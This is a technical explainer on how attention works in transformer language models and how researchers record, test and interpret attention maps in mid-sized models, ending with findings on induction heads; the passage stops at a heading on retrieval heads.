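# Tracing and testing attention between token positions in mid-sized language models

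## Attention probabilities and the two meanings of "causal"

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, carries information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and later language models kept the core of the design. For each position in the text, small units called attention heads each compute a set of probabilities over the positions they can draw from. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these probabilities in a table. Vaswani and colleagues inspected such tables and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, though researchers still dispute how far it does. A high probability describes only one step of the computation, so showing that one word influenced the output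 requires an experiment that changes something inside the model and measures the output again.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding. A text of *n* tokens has *n* positions, counted from the left. Each position has its own residual stream, a running vector that starts as the embedding and that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing and, at any depth, equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

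A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward network, which the literature usually calls an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If $x_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

where the MLP usually works on the stream after the attention block has added its part. Since layers only add, a vector that layer 3 writes is still present at layer 20 unless some layer in between cancels it. The analysis in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) depends on this property: heads can recover information many layers after an earlier component wrote it. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax, the function explained below, converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

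*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters based on the Llama design. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide at every position. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single pass over a text produces 1,024 tables of attention probabilities, one per head.

### One attention head, step by step

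The heads in a layer run in parallel and do not see each other's results. Take one of them, and write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as the layer receives it. The notation below, with row vectors, follows Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

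$$q_j = x_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

Queries and keys are used only for matching. The value is the vector that a position passes to another position that attends to it. All three are much shorter than the residual stream. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each has 64 entries, while the stream has 512.

To work out what position $i$ (the query position) reads from position $j$ (the key position), the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length $d_h$. The result is the attention score:

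$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The division keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d_h$. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows learning.

Next comes the causal mask. Training asks the model to predict every next token in a text, and the exercise would be worthless if a position could read the token it has to predict. So the head sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention probabilities, also called attention weights:

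$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights for each query position are positive and sum to 1. The attention map is the table of these weights for one head and one text, with query positions as rows and key positions as columns. The mask makes every entry above the table's diagonal zero.

Suppose a head's queries and keys each have 64 entries, and the dot products of the query at position 4 with the keys at positions 1 to 4 are 16, 0, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0.

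| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential of the score | 7.39 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Attention probability | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The exponentials sum to 12.11, and each probability is its exponential divided by that total (the listed probabilities sum to 0.99 because of rounding). Without the division by 8, position 1 would have received more than 0.999 of the weight.

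Some properties of the softmax are easy to miss in a finished map. Every finite score produces a weight above zero, so positions 2 and 4, which score 0, still receive 0.08 each. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would leave the row unchanged. The weight on each position also depends on the scores of the others. If the score of position 3 rose from 1 to 3, the weight on position 1 would fall from 0.61 to 0.25, even though its own score had not changed. For this reason, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it passed over the others.

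The head finishes by averaging the values with these weights and multiplying the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step differently, joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are mathematically the same, because cutting the large matrix into one slice per head makes the attention block's output a sum of the heads' contributions. An experimenter can therefore remove or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum in place.

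These formulas simplify current models in two ways. They omit the normalisation step that rescales each $x_j$ before the head uses it. They also omit the rotation that many models, including the Llama family, apply to queries and keys, by an angle that depends on position. Kamath and colleagues note that this rotation makes the scores reflect positional information that is not in the residual stream.

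### What a map displays and what it omits

Putting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas shows that the four matrices act in two pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and in what form. The division has become standard; the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains attention in the same terms.

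The formula for $a_{ij}$ does not include $W_{OV}$, so two heads with the same QK circuit but entirely different OV circuits would produce identical attention maps from the same input, even if one copied a name and the other copied almost nothing. Suppose that, in the worked example, the OV circuit turns the four positions into pushes of 0.1, 1, 3 and 1 towards a particular next token. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives about 0.06, 0.08, 0.67 and 0.08. Position 3 then supplies three quarters of the head's effect on that token, although position 1 has nearly three times as much weight in the map. Such mismatches are common in practice at attention sinks, which are positions (usually the first token) that receive much attention but contribute little useful content.

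Within one head, the QK and OV circuits separate exactly, given the vectors that reach the head. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records all its attention maps, and runs it again with the maps frozen at their recorded values. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. Across layers the two circuits mix, because a later head reads vectors that contain the output of earlier OV circuits. That output can change the later head's queries or keys, and therefore its map. A map from layer 20 depends on what the first 19 layers did as well as on its own head's QK circuit.

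### Attention as the only route between positions

A standard transformer combines vectors from different positions only in its attention blocks. The embedding, normalisation, MLP and unembedding each work on one position at a time, with the same weights for every position. One position can therefore influence another inside the network only through at least one attention head. With every head removed, the model could predict the next token only from the current one. Designs that add recurrent or convolutional layers have other routes between positions. Generation adds a route in any design, because the token the model produces at one position becomes the input at the next.

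A row of the map shows only what a position reads directly, so it can miss tokens whose information arrived through other positions. Suppose the head in the worked example is in layer 10, and that in layer 5 some head at position 3 placed a weight of 0.9 on position 2. From layer 5 onwards, the stream at position 3 carries material from position 2. When position 4 reads position 3 with weight 0.22, it takes in that material with a combined weight of 0.22 × 0.9, or about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for its direct reading of position 2. Even if the mask were changed so that position 4 could not read position 2, the indirect 0.20 would remain.

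Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head. Its attention map is the matrix product of the two heads' maps, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. The number of two-head routes grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head routes with the cube, but no single map shows any of them. Multiplying the weights also doesn't determine how much information gets through, because the MLPs in between can transform or erase it.

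The last position matters most for prediction because the model predicts the next token from that position's final vector. It is also the only position with access to the whole input, as Kulumba and colleagues observe. Earlier tokens can affect the prediction only if their information reaches this position, either in one step or through positions in between.

### The mask and the experiment

"Causal" in "causal mask" refers to order in time, meaning that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Software documentation uses "causal attention" and "causal language model" only in this sense. The mask is the same for every text. In a map of four positions, it leaves 10 of the 16 cells open, but it doesn't show which of those ten links a given output depends on.

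The experimental sense comes from statistics and medicine, where a treatment causes an outcome if giving it changes the outcome. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies this sense to language models by treating the network's graph of computations as the causal graph and every internal vector as a variable. An intervention, written do(*Z* = *z*′), replaces one variable's computed value with a chosen one, and the model then computes everything downstream as usual. A causal test makes an intervention and measures the change in the model's output. One example is attention knockout, which blocks chosen query positions from reading chosen key positions.

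The two senses are connected because the mask rules out some arrows in the causal graph. As McGrath and colleagues note, activations at a later position are never causal parents of activations at an earlier one. Only interventions can establish which of the remaining arrows matter for a particular text. McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal system to study it, but they do not claim that networks reason causally or form causal models of their training data.

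*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that a model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions, so experimenters can find the effect on that sentence by simple comparison. Clinical researchers can't do this, because they can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

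Vig and colleagues borrow an example from medicine. A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. Positions 2, 3 and 4 of the worked example form the same kind of chain. Position 4 can attend to position 2 directly, or it can attend to position 3 after position 3 has attended to position 2.

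Let $x$ be the token at position 2, $z(x)$ the state of position 3 that results from it, and $y(x, z)$ some measure of the output at position 4, for instance the logit of one candidate word. An experimenter swaps the token $x$ for another, $x'$. Then:

- The total effect is $y(x', z(x')) - y(x, z(x))$: swap the token and let everything downstream respond.
- The direct effect is $y(x', z(x)) - y(x, z(x))$: swap the token but hold position 3 at its old state.
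- The indirect effect is $y(x, z(x')) - y(x, z(x))$: keep the token but give position 3 the state it would have had after the swap.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal version of all three in terms of swapping internal values between runs.

With $y = 2x + 3z$ and $z = x$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 5, of which 2 is direct and 3 indirect. The two effects add up to the total because the equations are linear. If $y$ instead includes an interaction, so that $y = 2x + 3z + 4xz$, the total effect becomes 9 while the direct and indirect effects are still 2 and 3. Transformers have many such interactions. The softmax alone creates them, because a new state at position 3 changes its score and therefore the weight left for position 2.

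Papers deal with the missing 4 in different ways. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) measures the indirect effect by swapping the token, restoring position 3 to its old state, and seeing how much of the change disappears. In the example that gives 9 − 2 = 7, so the direct and indirect effects again add up to the total. An "indirect effect" of 3 in one paper and 7 in another can therefore describe the same model. The meaning of "direct" also depends on the choice of mediator. McGrath and colleagues use the word for the path from one layer's output along the residual stream to the logits, bypassing all later layers. Between positions, it means that information passes from one position to another without going through a third. A total effect of zero does not prove that no link exists, since a direct effect of 2 and an indirect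 effect of −2 cancel.

### Mid-sized models

Mid-sized here means a language model with roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters, the learned numbers in its matrices. These limits are a convention, and the architecture doesn't change at either one. The range excludes the largest commercial systems and the toy models with one or two attention layers on which Elhage and colleagues developed the QK and OV analysis.

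Much of the research on attention uses models in this range, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them. Researchers need the weights to access queries, keys and residual streams, and they cannot perform the interventions described above through a service that returns only text. These models also fit in the memory of a single large accelerator (the type of chip that runs neural networks) or a few smaller ones. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and one of 15 billion takes up 30. The computation needed for each run matters too, because causal tests can require many runs. Intervening on each head of Gaperon-8B separately takes 1,024 runs for a single text. Smaller models would need less memory and computation, but many mid-sized ones can do tasks of several steps, such as combining two facts from different parts of a text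 or working through a calculation in writing, and those tasks require the most information to move along indirect routes between positions.

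## Recording attention in models with billions of parameters

A mid-sized model normally doesn't save its attention maps, because the software that makes it fast discards each attention probability after using it. To keep the maps, a researcher has to change how the model computes attention, and for long texts the maps take up far more memory than the model.

### Why fast kernels never store the map

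A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator. *Attention backends*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers library, lists several kernels that compute the same attention function. The simplest, "eager", builds the full matrix of scores in memory, applies the softmax and multiplies the result by the values. FlashAttention instead splits the work into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. Most of its speed comes from never writing the full matrix to the accelerator's main memory.

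A softmax seems to need the whole row at once, because each weight depends on the row's total. FlashAttention gets round this with running sums. Take the scores 2, 0, 1 and 0 from the worked example above, in blocks of two. In the first block the kernel subtracts the largest score, 2, and gets exponentials of 1 and 0.135. It multiplies the values by these, keeps the weighted sum and the total of 1.135, and drops the scores. The second block adds exponentials of 0.368 and 0.135, which brings the total to 1.638, and the kernel divides the weighted sum by that total at the end. (Had the second block contained a score above 2, the kernel would have rescaled its earlier sums.)

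After the first block, position 1 seems to have a weight of 1/1.135, or 0.88. Its true weight is 1/1.638, or 0.61. By the time the kernel has the right total, it no longer holds the score for position 1, so it has no finished attention map to return.

### How much memory the maps need

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, like Gaperon-8B, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for each text. Storing them at 2 bytes per entry takes 2 × 1,024 × *n*² bytes for a text of *n* tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the memory. The table compares full storage with some options that use less memory.

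| Kept for one text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every map in full | 2 GiB | 32 GiB | 2 TiB |
| All queries and keys | 320 MiB | 1.25 GiB | 10 GiB |
| The 16 largest weights in each row | 96 MiB | 384 MiB | 3 GiB |
| The last row of each map | 2 MiB | 8 MiB | 64 MiB |

The cells above the diagonal are all zero, so storing only the lower triangle would nearly halve the storage in the first row. That saving makes little difference at 32,768 tokens.

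The eager implementation is enough for short texts. If the code moves each layer's attention maps off the accelerator before the next layer runs, the accelerator needs room for only one layer's maps, which take 1 GiB at 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, one layer's maps take 64 GiB, so eager attention becomes impractical even if the researcher plans to keep very little of the data.

Saving queries and keys avoids this problem, since the model can then run with a fast kernel. For each token and layer, Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 query numbers and 1,024 key numbers, or 320 KiB per token over all layers. The researcher later computes whichever rows are of interest, a few at a time: 256 rows of one head at 32,768 tokens take 16 MiB. Some fast kernels can also return the logarithm of each row's total, $L_i = \log \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. With that number saved, a single entry of the map needs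 only one query and one key:

$$a_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - L_i}$$

Storing only selected rows of each attention map takes even less space. The last row of every map shows which positions the final position attends to directly, but not the indirect routes by which information reaches it through other positions.

The remaining option is to reduce each map to a few numbers as the model runs and then discard it. HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention heads, works this way. Anthropic's *headvis* repository specifies metrics that are simple to calculate from the map, such as the entropy of a head's attention and its average weight on the previous token. For maps that are kept, it recommends storing only the largest weights in each row or those above a threshold. The 16 largest weights may add up to 0.95 in one row and 0.3 in another, so it is worth storing their sum too. With only summaries, answering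 a question thought of after the run usually requires another run.

### Current tools

In the Transformers library, a user records attention by loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and running it with `output_attentions=True`. The model holds one block of maps per layer in memory until the run ends, then returns them all. Setting "eager" explicitly is safer than relying on the library to switch, because when a user requests maps from a fast kernel, some versions fall back to eager with a warning and others stop with an error.

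The library also accepts a custom attention function, which receives each layer's queries, keys, values and mask. This function can call a fast kernel for the model's own output and compute a few chosen attention rows separately. Hugging Face warn that a custom function needs a matching mask function registered under the same name. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the model may silently lose its causal mask, padding mask or sliding window.

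TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, places hooks throughout a model where the user's code can read or change values during a run. Its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* page lists one hook for the attention scores before the softmax and another for the probabilities after it. Both hold a full query-by-key table for every head, so a user who caches everything stores each map twice, once as scores and once as probabilities. Until recently the library reimplemented every architecture. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that any divergence from the original model was a latent source of bugs, and that the new version instead wraps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it. The new version covers 48 architectures. The architecture adapters switch the model to eager attention so that the hooks have maps to read, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures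 package* notes for one of them.

With nnsight, a user writes ordinary Python inside a block that traces the model's run, and only the values marked for saving are kept afterward. Attention probabilities are often an intermediate variable inside a module, not its output, and nnsight can also access such variables in the module's code. It can run the same program on remote servers, and its documentation uses Llama-3.1-8B as the example. A smaller library built on nnsight, nnterp, gives the parts of different models the same names. In nnterp's *Advanced Features*, the user turns on attention probabilities when loading the model and can then read or edit them for any layer by its number.

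*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for looking at many texts at once. The tool has three parts: a browsing interface, a script that computes metrics and maps over a dataset in advance, and a server for live queries. Anthropic released the interface and a specification for the script and server, which users have to implement for their own model. Many can skip that step because Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, published downloadable data for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. All of this data comes from one collection of texts, so it may not include the kind of text a researcher wants to study.

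### Details of architecture that cause errors

Most of the errors below produce an attention map that looks normal, with positive weights in rows that sum to 1. They matter most to researchers who recompute maps from saved queries and keys, because they must repeat every step the model applied.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer. It still has 32 attention maps per layer, because each query head computes its own scores. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, also analyse one map per query head in the smaller Llama-3.2 models. Anyone recomputing the maps must pair each query head with the correct key head. In Llama-3.1-8B, query heads 0 to 3 use key head 0, heads 4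 to 7 use key head 1, and so on. Code that cycles through the key heads instead pairs query head 1 with key head 1 and gives wrong maps for most heads.

The formulas for an attention head left out rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys after the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce them. A hook placed directly on the output of these matrices therefore records the unrotated vectors. Llama models rotate the numbers in a query or key in pairs, and the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If the query and the key are both (1, 0) in that pair, their dot product is 1 before rotation. If they are three tokens apart, their dot product after rotation is the cosine of 3 radians, or −0.99. Some families, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, also normalise queries and keys before rotating them, so a recording has to include that step too.

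In a sliding-window layer, each position can attend to only a fixed number of recent positions. Gemma 3 has five such layers for every layer with full attention, with a window of 1,024 tokens in most sizes. Attention weights outside the window are zero by design, whatever the text is. Recomputing an attention map without the window gives weight to positions that the head could not attend to. Averages over layers need care because only the full-attention layers can contribute at a distance of 2,000 tokens.

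Score capping limits how large a score can get. Gemma 2 replaces each score $s$ with $50 \tanh(s/50)$ before the softmax. Scores of 60 and 50 become 41.7 and 38.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 3.6. If these were the only two positions, the first would receive a weight of 0.97 with the cap and more than 0.9999 without it. Gemma 3 dropped the cap, so code written for Gemma 2 does not carry over to Gemma 3.

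When a researcher runs texts of different lengths together, the shorter ones need padding with dummy tokens. The mask must exclude those tokens as keys, and the analysis must ignore their rows. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so 0 leaves a position readable and minus infinity blocks it. Hugging Face describes the common mistake of supplying 1 for readable and 0 for blocked. Adding 1 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 2.7, and adding 0 does nothing, so every position stays readable, including later ones. Running one text at a time avoids padding but is slower.

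The first token also needs checking because TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token by default, even for models trained without one, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. This shifts the original tokens one position later and gives the heads a different first token to use as an attention sink.

Numerical precision limits how accurately attention can be recorded. Most models run in bfloat16, a 2-byte format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rounding can change a score of about 20 by up to 0.06, which changes its exponential by about 6 percent. The other common 2-byte format, float16, is finer in that range but loses precision below about 0.00006, and attention spread evenly over 32,768 tokens would give each a weight of about 0.00003. It is better to compute the scores and the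 softmax in 4-byte float32 and convert the finished weights afterwards. Penzai's *induction heads 2B*, a notebook on a Gemma model, computes all activations in float32, although the model's weights are in bfloat16.

### Layers without a softmax map

Some recent open models have layers that don't compute a softmax attention map. The Qwen 3.5 models use three linear-attention layers for every softmax-attention layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 H models have nine layers of a state-space design called Mamba-2 for each attention layer, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 has only four attention layers. Falcon-H1 puts attention heads and Mamba-2 heads side by side in every layer, so each has softmax maps, but they show only part of the information that moves between positions. Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 use softmax attention throughout.

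Lin and Chanin count 192 attention heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B by multiplying 24 layers by 8 heads. But if the model follows its family's three-to-one pattern, only 6 of those layers, with 48 heads in total, have a softmax map. A model's configuration file usually lists the type of each layer, so it is worth reading before recording starts.

A linear-attention layer carries a fixed-size matrix, its state, from one position to the next. In a simple version, the layer shrinks the old state by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, adds the product of the new key and value, and reads the result with the query:

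$$S_i = g_i S_{i-1} + k_i^{\mathsf T} v_i, \qquad o_i = q_i S_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(g_{j+1} \cdots g_i\big)\,(q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The right-hand side looks like attention because the output is a weighted sum of earlier values. The coefficient on each value combines a match between query and key with a decay over distance. With a gate of 0.9 at every step, the decay alone reduces a coefficient to 35% of its initial size after ten tokens. A researcher can compute these coefficients and plot them as an attention map, but they can be negative and their rows do not sum to 1, so they should not be averaged with softmax weights or plotted on the same colour scale. The linear-attention layers in Qwen 3.5 also erase part of what the state already holds under a similar key, so each coefficient depends on the tokens in between. The Mamba-2 layers allow a similar calculation. Both kinds of layer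 first mix a few neighbouring tokens in a short convolution, which the coefficients do not include.

Researchers can also record the states and the gates. Tool support is still limited. Larson calls TransformerLens' implementations for hybrid and Mamba models rough and "proof-of-concept".

### From tokens to words and sentences

Tokenizers split long words, and readers usually want to know about words. Luger and colleagues give the example of "interpretability", which their model's tokenizer splits into "interpret" and "ability". Suppose one head produces the following map for the text "Good interpretability matters", with invented weights:

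| Query token | Good | interpret | ability | matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| interpret | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| ability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| matters | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

To turn this into a map of words, sum over the key tokens and average over the query tokens. For a query word $W$ and a key word $V$:

$$A_{WV} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{i \in W} \sum_{j \in V} a_{ij}$$

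"Matters" attends to "interpretability" with weight 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The two halves of "interpretability" attend to "Good" with weights 0.6 and 0.2, which average to 0.4, and to their own word with weights 0.4 and 0.8, which average to 0.6.

| Query word | Good | interpretability | matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| interpretability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| matters | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

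Every row still sums to 1. The weights within a row are shares of one total, so they can be summed over the key tokens. Each query token has its own total, so the rows are averaged over the query tokens. Summing over the query tokens would have given "interpretability" a row that sums to 2. Averaging over the key tokens would have cut the weight from "matters" to "interpretability" from 0.5 to 0.25 without adding the missing 0.25 to any other word.

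The same rule works for sentences, where the choice matters more. Suppose a later sentence gives a total weight of 0.4 to each of two earlier sentences, one with 4 tokens and one with 20. Averaging over the key tokens gives 0.1 and 0.02, so the short sentence appears to receive five times as much attention. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averages over all token pairs in its sentence maps of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, so a sentence's length can affect its score.

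Totals have the opposite bias and favor longer sentences. A head that spread its attention evenly over a text would give the 20-token sentence five times the total of the 4-token one, even though each token received the same attention. The average measures how concentrated a head's attention is on a sentence, and the total measures how much of its attention the sentence receives. A careful study states which measure it uses and checks that its ranking of sentences does not simply follow their length.

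### Correcting for position and distance

Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the average weight shrinks as the text gets longer, from 0.1 in row 10 to 0.001 in row 1,000. Multiplying each weight by the number of readable positions in its row puts rows on a common scale, where 1 means the weight is equal to the row's average.

A related problem is that column averages are higher for early tokens even when every position spreads its attention evenly. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would then receive an average weight of about 0.0075 from the positions that can read it, which is about seven times the roughly 0.001 that the token at position 900 receives.

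Real heads also tend to favour nearby tokens. Dangal and Shakya averaged the weights of all heads and layers in Llama-3.2-1B by distance, using texts of up to 512 tokens. Relative to its value at 5 tokens, the average weight was 45 percent lower at 10 tokens, 67 percent lower at 20 and 90 percent lower at 80. A raw weight of 0.01 that would be ordinary on the previous sentence would therefore be unusually high on one from 80 tokens back. One correction is to measure each head's average weight at every distance over many texts, then divide each new weight by the average for its distance. A simpler one, used by Bogdan and colleagues, is to include only pairs of sentences at least four apart. Both corrections remove real information about a head that attends mainly to the previous token, so the raw map is worth keeping as well.

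Attention sinks can spoil these averages. Dangal and Shakya found 3.7 times as much weight at a distance of exactly 100 tokens as at a distance of 5. Their sampling method had made the 100-token distance coincide with the first token of the text, so they excluded that distance from the analysis. HeadVis leaves out the first row and column when it looks for a head's largest weights. Others drop the first column and rescale the rest of each row to sum to 1, which can exaggerate small differences. If the first token holds 0.95 of the weight, rescaling turns a weight of 0.03 into 0.6. The sink's original share should therefore appear next to any rescaled map.

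### Checking a recording

It takes seconds to check that each map has as many rows and columns as the text has tokens, that its rows sum to 1 within rounding error, and that the cells above the diagonal or outside any sliding window are zero. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* describes similar tests that run automatically when a model loads. They check the shape of the maps and the sums of their rows, and confirm that editing the probabilities changes the model's output, which would not happen if the tool had returned a copy that the model never uses.

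The model should also give the same predictions with recording on and off, apart from small rounding differences. This check would have caught a bug in the Transformers library that Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* repaired. The fast kernel could apply the causal rule without an explicit mask, so the library sometimes left the mask out. When a user requested attention maps, the library switched to eager attention, which needs the mask, and without it positions could attend to later tokens. The Gemma, Cohere, DBRX and OLMo models had the same code. The developers added tests that compare the two implementations' outputs.

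The rows of a recomputed attention map sum to 1 even if query heads are paired with the wrong key heads or the rotary position embedding is missing, so checking the sums is not enough. A stricter test is to multiply each map by the recorded values, apply the output matrix $W_O$, add up the heads and compare the result with the vector that the attention block wrote to the residual stream. The two should agree to within rounding error at every position.

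Finally, a short string of random tokens, repeated once, can expose labelling mistakes because the expected attention pattern is known. Most language models have induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If the original string has 50 tokens, an induction head at position 60 should attend strongly to position 11. A peak at position 10 or 12 suggests that the labels are off by one, often because of an extra opening token.

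## What attention maps show across large samples of text

An attention map describes one head on one text, and almost any pattern can appear in it by chance, so researchers look for patterns that hold across many texts. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60 percent of the attention went to sinks, which the paper defines broadly to include the opening token, the first 64 positions of a passage, newlines, and any other token that attracts more than 5 percent of the passage's attention. The table shows where the rest went.

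| Key position, relative to the query position | Share of attention outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The query position itself and the 64 tokens before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match for the current one | 3.4% |
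| An earlier copy of the current token, or the token before that copy | 2.5% |

Few heads specialise in one kind of attention. Oskin split these rows into finer categories and found that the median head's largest category held only 23 percent of its attention outside the sinks. By this measure, 1,005 of the 1,024 heads were diffuse, 18 were mixed, and only one came close to specialising in a single category. The well-known head types mostly describe tendencies in heads whose attention is spread over several categories. These figures come from one model run on fiction, and they could differ for code or legal text, which repeats exact phrases more often.

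### Previous-token heads and induction heads

A previous-token head places most of its weight on the token just before the query position. Its main known use is to supply information to induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives the example of a text that contains "vintage cars" and, later, "vintage" again. At "cars", a previous-token head copies information about "vintage" into the residual stream. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second "vintage" matches this information, so the head attends to "cars". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of "cars" as the next token. Because induction heads depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer, single-layer models don't develop them.

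Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads from the weights of two-layer models without MLPs. That analysis was too hard for larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one earlier in the string, and raises that token's logit. Using random strings rules out heads that only guess a plausible next word. Across 34 models, they found that induction heads form early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and that models become much better at using earlier context in the same period. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability, but described their evidence for this in large models as only correlational.

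The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) writes it for an input made of an opening token at position 0 and a string of $N$ random tokens that occurs twice:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{i,\;i-N+1}$$

The score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1, and with $N = 50$ a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

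Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B (some 30 heads) had prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more, with a few as high as 0.98. They used only this score and noted that identifying a true induction head requires verifying its mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a much lower count for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also tests for copying, by measuring how far each head's output raises the logit of the token it should copy, and only seven of 1,024 heads fall in the top 5 percent on both scores. Because this cut-off is relative, about 51 heads pass each test regardless of how the model behaves, and two or three would pass both by chance if the scores were unrelated. Seven is more than chance, but most of the heads that match prefixes best are not among the strongest copiers. The number of induction heads found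 in a model therefore depends a good deal on the test.

Random strings also don't show how often induction matters in ordinary text. In the novels, only 3.4 percent of the attention outside the sinks went to induction targets, and half of that matched on a state from the middle layers instead of the token itself. The preference for induction targets was stronger when a longer phrase recurred. Oskin compared the attention on each induction target with the same head's average at that distance. Over all heads, the ratio was 1.7 when one token matched, 3.8 when two matched and 4.6 when three or more did. For one head in layer 18, it rose from 21 with one matching token to 176 with two.

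### Retrieval heads

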